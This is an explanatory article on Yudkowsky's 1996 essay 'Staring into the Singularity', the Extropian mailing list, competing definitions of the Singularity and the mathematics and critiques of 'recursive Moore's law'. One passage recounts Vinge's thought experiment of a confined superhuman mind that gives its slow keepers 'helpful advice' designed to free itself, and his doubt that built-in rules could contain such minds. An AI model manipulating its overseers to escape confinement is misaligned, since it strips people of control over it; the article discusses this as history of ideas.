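# "Staring into the Singularity" and the 1990s case for building superintelligence as fast as possible

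## The essay, its author and the mailing list where it appeared

"Staring into the Singularity" is an essay about the future of intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky put on his personal web page in November 1996, when he was 17. It is an early and unusually blunt argument that people should build something smarter than themselves as soon as they can. Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would soon create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". Yudkowsky later co-founded an institute to bring about the Singularity, but then turned against his own argument. He is now among the best-known opponents of a race to build superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

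Yudkowsky announced the essay on 18 November 1996 in an email to the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. The message, *Sites* (1996), is a few lines long and introduces two new web pages, which he judged to be "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". He told the list that in the essay he tried to "drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", a provisional goal for humanity: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" If nobody can picture what comes after the Singularity, little remains to discuss except how to get there. But the same premise makes it harder to defend rushing towards it.

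The companion page, "Algernon's Law", was about making people smarter. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation temporarily makes Algernon, a laboratory mouse, more intelligent. Yudkowsky's law is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is "a net evolutionary disadvantage", presumably because evolution would otherwise have made the change already. He nevertheless included a step-by-step guide to producing a person with enhanced talents for creative design and causal analysis. In 1996, then, he was considering human enhancement as well as machine intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he called artificial intelligence the best candidate for creating the Singularity and argued that it would be easier to develop than intelligence enhancement.

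### Yudkowsky before the essay

The encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979, so he had turned seventeen two months before he wrote to the list. The science journalist John Horgan, who interviewed him years later in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, notes that he never attended college and finds in his writing the arrogance of the autodidact, "edges undulled by formal education".

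On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky told the list how he had come to the subject, in a post titled *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about scientists with outsized plans. He wanted to build his own planet, explore the galaxy without dying, and walk through his favourite fantasy worlds as a mind inside a computer. Then he borrowed Vinge's "True Names" from the library and, on page 47, read Vinge's prediction of a kind of singularity in human history, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right and then that he now knew what he would do with his life, and the essay followed within months.

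He wrote this account nearly two years after the event, in a post arguing that a good philosophy contradicts its owner's wishes, which may partly explain why the conversion sounds so neat. In the same post he admitted that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He had been sure that the Powers (the list's word, taken from a Vinge novel, for beings far beyond human intelligence) would be ethical, and had therefore assumed that he would survive and become one. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this guaranteed his survival. His email signature had also become more careful. In 1996 it included the disclaimer "I'm not telling you everything I know", and by September 1998 it ended with "everything I think I know".

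### The Extropians and their list

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. Readers who recognised their own views in it began to call themselves extropians, according to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues). More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" is a play on "entropy", a measure of disorder in physics. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and an Extropian as someone who seeks to increase it.

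Max More presented Extropianism as one brand of transhumanism. Transhumanists share the humanist's trust in reason and progress, and also argue that people should use technology to move beyond the present human condition. Hibbert and colleagues add that transhumanists usually expect evolution, especially of intelligence, to accelerate, and think it important to help it along. Many Extropians planned to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that later medicine could revive them. They leaned libertarian. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, traces their faith in "spontaneous order", the order that free markets produce without a planner, to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand.

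Outsiders tended to find all this either funny or alarming. McClellan (1995) profiled the movement for the British newspaper *The Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*. He sat in a Los Angeles apartment with a young man named Jay Prime Positive and talked about the body he would like to live in after leaving his present one. The article also says that Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, relays the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that superintelligent robots will look back on humans as a failed experiment. IEET records that Moravec gave the keynote at the Extropy Institute's first conference, in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans.

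These were convenient first readers for Yudkowsky because he did not have to persuade them that machines could think or that the human body could be improved. Some had already heard that humanity might be surpassed. But he also asked everyone to serve a single goal whose results nobody could foresee. This demand fit the movement less well than his premises did, because More's principles centre on human well-being and self-improvement.

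The mailing list suited Yudkowsky, who was 17 and had no credentials, because he could announce his essay without an editor's approval and critics could address him directly. On an email list, software forwards each subscriber's messages to all the others. Anyone can answer, usually by quoting a few lines and writing underneath, and an argument can run through dozens of replies in a few days. The group's habits also helped. Hibbert and colleagues list several traits that go with calling oneself an extropian, including refusing to treat authorities as the final word and disagreeing with at least one other extropian on at least one point.

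### Moore's law, nanotechnology, uploading and seed AI

Members of the list used four ideas so freely that they seldom stopped to explain them.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. This observation became known as Moore's law, though futurists of the 1990s used the name more loosely for the steady growth of computing power. Hibbert and colleagues put the doubling time for performance per dollar at about two years and trace the trend back to ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s.

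Nanotechnology, in these texts, means machines that build things molecule by molecule, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed. Its advocates pointed to biology as proof that molecular machinery can work, noting that some bacteria copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. They expected robots small enough to repair a cell from inside, and desktop factories that could make almost anything, including more factories, in hours. The FAQ's answer on nanotechnology says this could come in as little as ten years, though its writer guessed 20 or 25. Yudkowsky came to see these machines as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

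Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. Proponents reason that memory and personality lie in the connections between nerve cells, so an exact enough working model of those connections would be the same person. Hibbert and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which tiny computers replace a living brain's neurons little by little without interrupting consciousness. They expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain. For people who hoped to take part in the Singularity themselves, uploading was the obvious way to do it.

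A seed AI is a program that starts out less able than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) describes a loop in which a more intelligent program makes its own code more efficient, and the more efficient code yields more intelligence from the same hardware. The process sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large, but stalls if the gains shrink. The closest working example he could name was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design. Eurisko could not program abilities for itself in new fields, and Yudkowsky took this as a precedent for where a seed AI might get stuck.

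The idea shifted the emphasis of his argument from hardware to software. He later told Horgan that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem.

### The layout of the essay and its versions

*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, the version of the essay dated 27 May 2001, opens with Moore's law and the question of what will happen to a two-year doubling of computing speed once "computer-based AIs are doing the research". The blogger Laurel Papworth quoted the next lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* in October 2005, without naming the version she used. In those lines, computing speed doubles two years after AIs reach human equivalence, again a year later, and then after six months, three months and six weeks, followed by the single word "Singularity". Yudkowsky estimates that AIs will reach the human level in 2021, and adds that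 he would like to do it sooner. Hibbert and colleagues report that the most common guess among Extropians was that the Singularity would begin around 2035.

After discussing speed, Yudkowsky turns to minds that are better than human ones in kind. One of his ideas here is the "Perceptual Transcend", a step after which a mind perceives directly what it previously had to work out. In a list post of December 1996, *Re: Singularity-worship*, he suggested that enough computing power would let a Power take in all human knowledge this way, and that a single such step would be a Singularity "for all intents and purposes". He also admitted inventing the idea in about thirty seconds. He deliberately did not base the discussion on a formal definition of "smarter". In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he recalls that in 1996 he would have refused to define intelligence mathematically. He had seen AI researchers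 define the word as something narrow, such as logical reasoning, build a simple program that did it, and announce that they had created intelligence.

He concludes from the gap between human and greater minds that describing life after the Singularity is a waste of effort. In "The Interim Meaning of Life," he then tells readers what to do instead.

He kept revising the essay for more than four years, while his other writing moved on around it:

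- 18 November 1996: Yudkowsky announces the essay on the Extropians list.
- September 1998: List members discuss the Singularity at length, and Yudkowsky concedes errors in the essay.
- 1998: He publishes "Singularity Analysis", which began as a response to the Singularity Colloquium, an exchange of comments on Vinge's idea by More, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others.
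- 1999 to 2000: He writes and revises "The Plan to Singularity", a programme for building a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005.
- July 2000: Yudkowsky and his supporters found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit organisation and the forerunner of today's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He soon marks much of the "Plan" as obsolete, since he now expects a private research team to build the seed AI without the open-source industry he had wanted to create.
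- 27 May 2001: Version 1.2.5 of the essay appears.

The revisions have confused later readers. In the comments on *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications*, a LessWrong forum post, someone asks how an essay from 1996 can mention an institute founded in 2000. The explanation given is that the earliest copy the commenter could find was one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000, adding links to the institute's website.

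A sentence from version 1.2.5 is therefore weak evidence of what Yudkowsky wrote at 17. The source for the year 2021 is Papworth's copy, which she made almost nine years after the announcement, and he may have calculated the year at any time before his last revision. Messages to the list are better evidence for the early wording because each is dated in the archive, and members disputing a passage often pasted it into their replies, where he could no longer revise it.

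## What "the Singularity" meant before the essay, and the claims bundled in the word

Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from Vinge, who was not the first to use it and did not always mean the same thing by it. By 1996 it could stand for at least three predictions: that technology would change very fast, that smarter-than-human minds would appear, and that nobody could foresee what came after them. A person can believe any one of these without the others, but Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence quickly draws on all three.

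### Von Neumann, Good and the machine that designs machines

The earliest statement that later writers usually cite comes from a tribute the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in May 1958 to John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and computer pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives this as one of two early examples of the idea.

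In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has one at zero, because its value grows without limit as x approaches zero. Ulam used the word without that precision. His sentence, a recollection of what von Neumann had said, gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

Sandberg's other example comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first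 such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The first steps of the argument are hard to fault. If people can build a machine that outdoes them at everything, then it also outdoes them at building machines. But this supports only one round of improvement. An explosion needs many rounds, and each must make the next at least as easy. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't address this condition. Yudkowsky later put much the same condition on his seed AI.

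Sandberg's quotation of the passage stops just before the condition about docility. Vinge included the condition but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". Good did offer a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge called it wonderful but admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what the superior party would gain.

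Two writers quantified the idea in the 1980s. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, modelled what would happen once machines matched the whole community of computer scientists and sped up their own progress. His curve reached infinity at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992 accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which might make the shortfall as much as ten billionfold. With hardware power doubling every two years, the smaller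 gap would close in about twenty years and the larger one in about sixty-six.

### Vinge in 1983 and 1993

Vinge used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He compared the event to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. The comparison shifted the word's emphasis from the pace of change to the limits of foresight. Vinge had felt those limits as a science-fiction writer. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but he later wrote that they were running into "an opaque wall across the future", and that it was getting closer.

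The full argument came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Someone develops a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
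- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected this trend to lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

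Vinge argued by analogy that change would be rapid once superhuman intelligence existed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to try each variation out in the real world. Humans can run a "what-if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals, and they might create their own successors even more quickly. The analogy makes a speed-up plausible but gives no rate. Vinge was firmer that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches".

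He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If neurons are that powerful, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose are right to doubt that machines can think, people would be unable to automate the design of better hardware, and performance curves would start to flatten in the early 2000s. Progress would end, though the period would look like a golden age.

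But Vinge thought the Singularity would happen if it was possible, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it, work would continue, since a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He gave little support for this beyond the general pressure to compete. The argument is strongest for projects that are cheap and easy to hide, and Vinge did not consider how well governments might police expensive ones.

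Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology advocate, accepted that such minds were coming but thought people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to plan for every half-minute the masters experience. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

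This prisoner is only a fast human, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, which speed alone would not produce. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He was not reassured by the idea of building rules into the machine either, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

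He thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, and he could imagine worse. Minds of roughly human ability would still be useful, but some might exist only to process signals as components of larger minds. Even the best future troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, and one that grew enough to avoid this might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it used to be.

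Vinge's paper does not read like a call to hurry. Its subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and its abstract asks whether, if such progress is unavoidable, events can "be guided so that we may survive". Despite his technological optimism, Vinge said he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He did recommend research into what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people smarter, which would bring the Singularity closer. His suggestions included teams of humans and programs at chess tournaments, better software for group work, and the Internet. He thought this would be easier than pure AI and had hoped to find it clearly safer, but he ended up sure only that it might give people more options. Amplified individuals could become a "rather sinister elite", he wrote, because humans evolved to treat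 competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

Vinge compared the situation to an avalanche, which people cannot stop, though a small push can start it in one direction or another. Yudkowsky added the demand to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". Inevitability does not support that demand, because an event that is certain to come may still go better if it comes later.

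### Taking the word apart

In 1998, members of the Extropians list tried to settle what they meant by "the Singularity." Hanson collected comments from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, Nick Bostrom, found that people used the word for three separate things: a time when technology develops extremely fast ("Verticality"), the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence ("Superintelligence"), and a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing ("Unpredictability," or the prediction horizon).

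Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, includes the first of these but not superintelligence. Good's argument includes both the speed and the superintelligence, but not a limit to prediction. Vinge's paper includes all three, though Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge meant all of them as parts of the definition. If the first two came true and people could still predict a good deal, it would be unclear whether there had been no Singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth clearing up so that people did not talk past one another.

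One of the three claims can hold without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology and no superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but human engineers would still have to design every complicated machine and medical instrument, and it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things. He did not think this would be a Singularity, and Vinge would presumably have classed it with the glut of riches. Someone relying only on Ulam's sentence might well call it a Singularity.

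Superintelligence can also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg gives a simple model of this, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, which he calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence starts lower and grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, passing the human level at t = (X − a)/b. This still surprises people, because they notice differences between minds near their own level much more than differences between minds far below it. Sandberg represents the machine intelligence that people perceive as an exponential, e^(a+bt), which looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. Max More expected superintelligence eventually but doubted that it would come so fast, because he thought it would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

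Bostrom's remaining case is a superintelligence whose effects people can foresee, at least in outline. Its builders might choose its values, and it could then use its advanced technology to make the world conform to them. Anyone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would become. His example was a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. People could predict that outcome even if no one could understand its methods. The case depends on the builders getting the values right, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake.

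Bostrom also had a practical reason to keep Unpredictability out of the definition. In its full form, it means that people can know nothing about what follows the Singularity, including how their present actions will affect it, so they have no reason to try to make it go well. This is also a problem for the case for speed, since someone who can foresee nothing about the outcome cannot say that having it sooner is better. *What is the Singularity?*, on the futurist website *Transpolitica*, takes the milder position that people can expect profound changes without knowing which ones, and so have good reason to act urgently. That supports preparing early but does not show that anyone should want the Singularity itself to come early.

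Anders Sandberg listed three types of Singularity in the same period. In the first, the Transcension, humans become something completely different and unknowable. He thought this version the most dangerous because it tends to end discussion, much as "the Will of God" does. The second is the Inflexion Point, where progress is at its fastest and begins to slow, and the third is the prediction horizon. In *The Singularity*, on his Transhuman Page website, he conceded that there was "no clear definition" and noted that the Extropians' FAQ used the word for the time of fastest technological development.

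The Inflexion Point is almost the opposite of runaway growth. Sandberg's later survey models it with the logistic equation X′(t) = r(K − X)X, where X is what people know, K is everything there is to know, and r sets the pace. Knowledge grows exponentially at first. Its growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows as less remains to discover. The FAQ's common guess of 2035 may therefore refer to a different event from the one Yudkowsky placed in 2021.

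By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "the Singularity" in the literature, including one in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. He sorted most of the discussion into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky had already divided writers on the Singularity into three schools along nearly the same lines, and had given each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

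| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much the future will change. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human will create a future that differs in kind from the present. | Predicting a smarter mind takes an equally smart one, so the future is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
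| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky wrote that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that such a forecast is impossible, and the intelligence-explosion school holds that progress would be faster than forecast, because the new minds will work at the speed of transistors. He complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He did not count the Inflexion Point as a school because it was only a definition, with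 no argument.

Yudkowsky's account is very useful as a guide to what people were claiming, but it oversimplifies the history. It states that Vinge coined the word and that the event horizon is its original meaning. But Ulam had used the word in print in 1958, in a sentence about the pace of change, and Vinge himself had called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity. Vinge's paper also describes a runaway of the kind that Yudkowsky attributes to Good.

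Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who later did most to popularise the word, belongs in the accelerating-change school. In Sandberg's summary of the "law of accelerating returns", which Kurzweil set out in 2001, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces better methods that create the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. In this account, success also attracts resources, which makes the rate of growth itself increase. When one method reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it and growth continues.

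Kurzweil's thesis describes a trend that runs through all of history and doesn't need a superhuman mind to start. It treats the curve as a reliable basis for forecasts even where Vinge expected forecasting to fail. A long slowdown in chip-making would weaken the case for Kurzweil's curve but would only delay the outcome Good predicted. Kurzweil published this version five years after Yudkowsky's essay, so it cannot have been a source for the original, though it has much in common with the essay's opening on Moore's law.

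### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and Vinge's clarification

Vinge answered his commentators on the list in September 1998, and his position was milder than many had assumed. He reduced it to two claims. The first was that creating superhuman intelligence seemed to him "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which replaced the opaque wall with a difference of degree. He added that neither claim restricts what the world would be like afterwards, and that he enjoyed speculating about it even though he supposed he had no business doing so.

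Vinge's definition no longer included speed either. He now sorted the future into three possibilities: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, intelligence passes from the human level to something far greater within hours or months. In a soft takeoff, this takes years or decades. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if the route was AI. Intelligence amplification might be slow to develop but explosive once it happened.

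Vinge also ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he said it was "really foolish" to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, networks made up of many small interacting processes. The second was that no Singularity happens, because people never get beyond existing software engineering and fail to manage the complexity of their programs. He rated intelligence amplification and "Metaman" equally likely in third place. Metaman is Gregory Stock's name for a global superorganism of people and machines, and Vinge expected it to take off very gently. His four scenarios did not include a seed AI from a single team, the route that Yudkowsky came to favour.

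Another list member, Michael Lorrey, proposed dropping the idea that the Singularity was an event. He described it as a horizon that recedes as people approach it. Their own intelligence grows along the way, so they see further, always regard themselves as human, and never reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human might well see it that way. He kept the term "Singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish, to a human. He also doubted that the same person would still be there to look back. One could call a child an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the change is so great that a moving horizon seems the wrong way to describe it.

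The clarification frustrated Robin Hanson. He had argued that most thoughtful people would grant that almost anything might happen over a billion years, and that Vinge's view was radical because he expected it within a few years of the first superhuman minds. Hanson had been asking for an argument for that timing. He now concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the dramatic opinions about speed were separate from it and undefended. Two days later he told the list that the closest thing he had found to a coherent argument for explosive growth was in the opening of Yudkowsky's essay.

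## The doubling argument: computers that speed up their own improvement

The passage Hanson singled out starts from Moore's law. Chips get faster because engineers work to make them faster. If computers took over that work, each improvement would also speed up the computers doing it, so the next improvement would arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky posted this argument to the list on 16 November 1996, two days before he announced the essay. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, then restated the rule in "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The two statements are equivalent for human researchers, but not for researchers who run on the machines they are improving. In that case, he wrote, computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". He called this "recursive Moore's Law".

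The four years come from adding up the gaps between doublings. Start the clock when computers can do the research as fast as people can. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

The first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it. Each doubling therefore uses half the time left before the four-year mark, so an endless series of them fits into four years.

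### Why the curve reaches infinity

Ordinary exponential growth gives a finite number for any date, however steep the curve. To see why this case differs, let C be the speed of computers, with C = 1 for the speed of a human researcher. Under Moore's law with human engineers, speed grows in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC

A two-year doubling time makes k equal to (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a year. When the computers do the research, they get through C years of work in each calendar year, so the right-hand side gains a second factor of C:

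dC/dt = kC²

Dividing by C² and integrating from C = 1 at t = 0 gives 1 − 1/C = kt, which rearranges to:

C = 1/(1 − kt)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/k, or about 2.9 years, when the speed becomes infinite. This is sooner than the four years in the step-by-step version because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, rather than waiting for a full doubling before they move to faster machines.

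Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached the same curve by assuming instead that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed. He then called the first assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. Growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but speed again becomes infinite in a finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec could not solve the cases in between, but any power of knowledge above the first also leads to infinite speed in a finite time.

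No physical computer can be infinitely fast, so the curve has to stop somewhere. Mitchell Porter (1997), in *COMP/MISC*, a message to the list, used Drexler's rough guess that technology built from ordinary atoms could run about a million times faster than a brain. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, or forty subjective years of work. Porter counted the first doubling as one year and got a total just short of two calendar years. If the first doubling takes two years, as Yudkowsky assumed, the total is just short of four. The scenario then amounts to forty years of hardware progress in four, which would still be extraordinary but is a much more definite claim than infinite speed.

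### When each doubling takes more work

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. Hanson had already raised a similar problem, that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied on 16 November that recursive Moore's law could outrun any task, "no matter *how* it scales up". But making a computer faster is also a task, and his answer fails if that task gets harder quickly enough.

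Suppose each doubling needs g times as much work as the one before. The researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last.

| Work per doubling, compared with the one before | Years between doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
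| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | A steady doubling every two years |
| 2.5 times as much | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 … | Growth slows down |

The total for any g below 2 is 4/(2 − g) years. Diminishing returns therefore turn the runaway into ordinary growth only if the work needed at least doubles with each doubling of speed. Most of the later dispute is about which row of the table describes the real world, or about delays that the table leaves out.

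The starting date differs between versions of the text. In the one Hanson quoted in 1998, computers reach human equivalence around 2035 at the old rate of progress. In the one Papworth quoted in 2005, the date is 2021. Yudkowsky used current computing speeds, a doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate when computers would match the brain. Fourteen years is seven doublings at the two-year rate, so a 128-fold change in the estimate for the brain would account for the whole difference. The estimates at the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop had differed by a factor of ten million. The method estimates only when the hardware would be powerful enough, and by the end of 2021 no computer could take over an engineer's job.

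### What the list objected to

Hanson answered within a day, in two lines. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. William Kitchen, another member, thought the first point didn't apply, because the scenario begins with computers that are already as intelligent as people and then only needs them to get faster. He agreed with the second point because engineers designing computers already used computers to lay out circuits, simulate chips, check designs for errors and keep track of more information than anyone could hold in mind. The number of engineers had also grown.

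This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which treats Moore's law as a record of what minds of constant ability achieve in two years. If the engineers' effective speed had been rising and the doubling time had still not shortened, each doubling must have taken more work than the last. In the extreme case, where the whole design effort doubled in speed with every generation of chips, the historical record would belong in the third row of the table, and replacing people with computers would change little. Kitchen expected a curve much like the existing one, with a constant but possibly shorter doubling time.

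Damien Sullivan made the same objection in September 1998, apparently independently. Engineers use each chip to help design a faster one, and Sullivan doubted that anyone could have designed the chips of the day without their predecessors, at least not in two years. He also thought it misleading to compare computers with the total of human thought, since most of a brain's effort goes on seeing, hearing, talking and dealing with office politics. He accepted that computers would take over more of the work, but didn't see why growth would then be explosive instead of exponential.

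Eugene Leitl rejected the first premise. He wrote in 1996 that computer power was no longer doubling steadily, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising and bloated software used up the gains. He recalled that his old home computer had started in about a second. Leitl expected computer power to jump once massively parallel machines became common, then stall at the limits of printing circuits with light until nanotechnology arrived.

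Hanson gave his fullest criticism on 18 September 1998. He was unsure whether Yudkowsky meant that the rate of improvement depends on all human thinking or only on thinking about computer hardware, and he saw problems with both readings. On the first, he noted that the human population grew for millennia while computers did not improve at all, and that it had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in doubling times. On the second, he said that as far as he knew, doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of hardware researchers, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He doubted that the doubling time would halve if the industry doubled its research staff the next year.

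The population figures count against a simple link between total brainpower and progress, but rather less against Yudkowsky's scenario, which involves faster researchers rather than more of them. People working side by side duplicate one another's efforts and have to wait for one another's results, problems that a person who thinks twice as fast does not have.

Hanson's other argument, from his comment on Vinge, does apply to fast researchers. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of another year of study eventually falls. Factory workers get quicker with practice, but by less and less. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder". He added that a faster mind cuts the cost of some kinds of production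 once, which raises output once but does not imply faster growth afterwards.

Max More's doubts about money, experiments and cooperation concern what happens outside the researcher's head, where fast thinking does not help. Suppose that six months of every two-year doubling goes on building factories and testing chips, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this part. The time between doublings would then shrink towards six months but never fall below it. Computers would eventually become about four times faster every year, but their speed would never become infinite.

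More also asked why human-level AIs should be better at producing superhuman minds than human scientists had been. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he strengthened it. He noted that nearly all humans are about equally intelligent, which might mean that a universal bottleneck at that level would stall AIs too. He answered that genes direct the wiring of the brain and people have never redesigned their own minds, so the level at which evolution left them is little evidence of where a program that rewrites itself would stop. He guessed that such a program would get stuck somewhere below the human level and then shoot past it. If it did stall at the human level, he expected the stall to last ten years at most.

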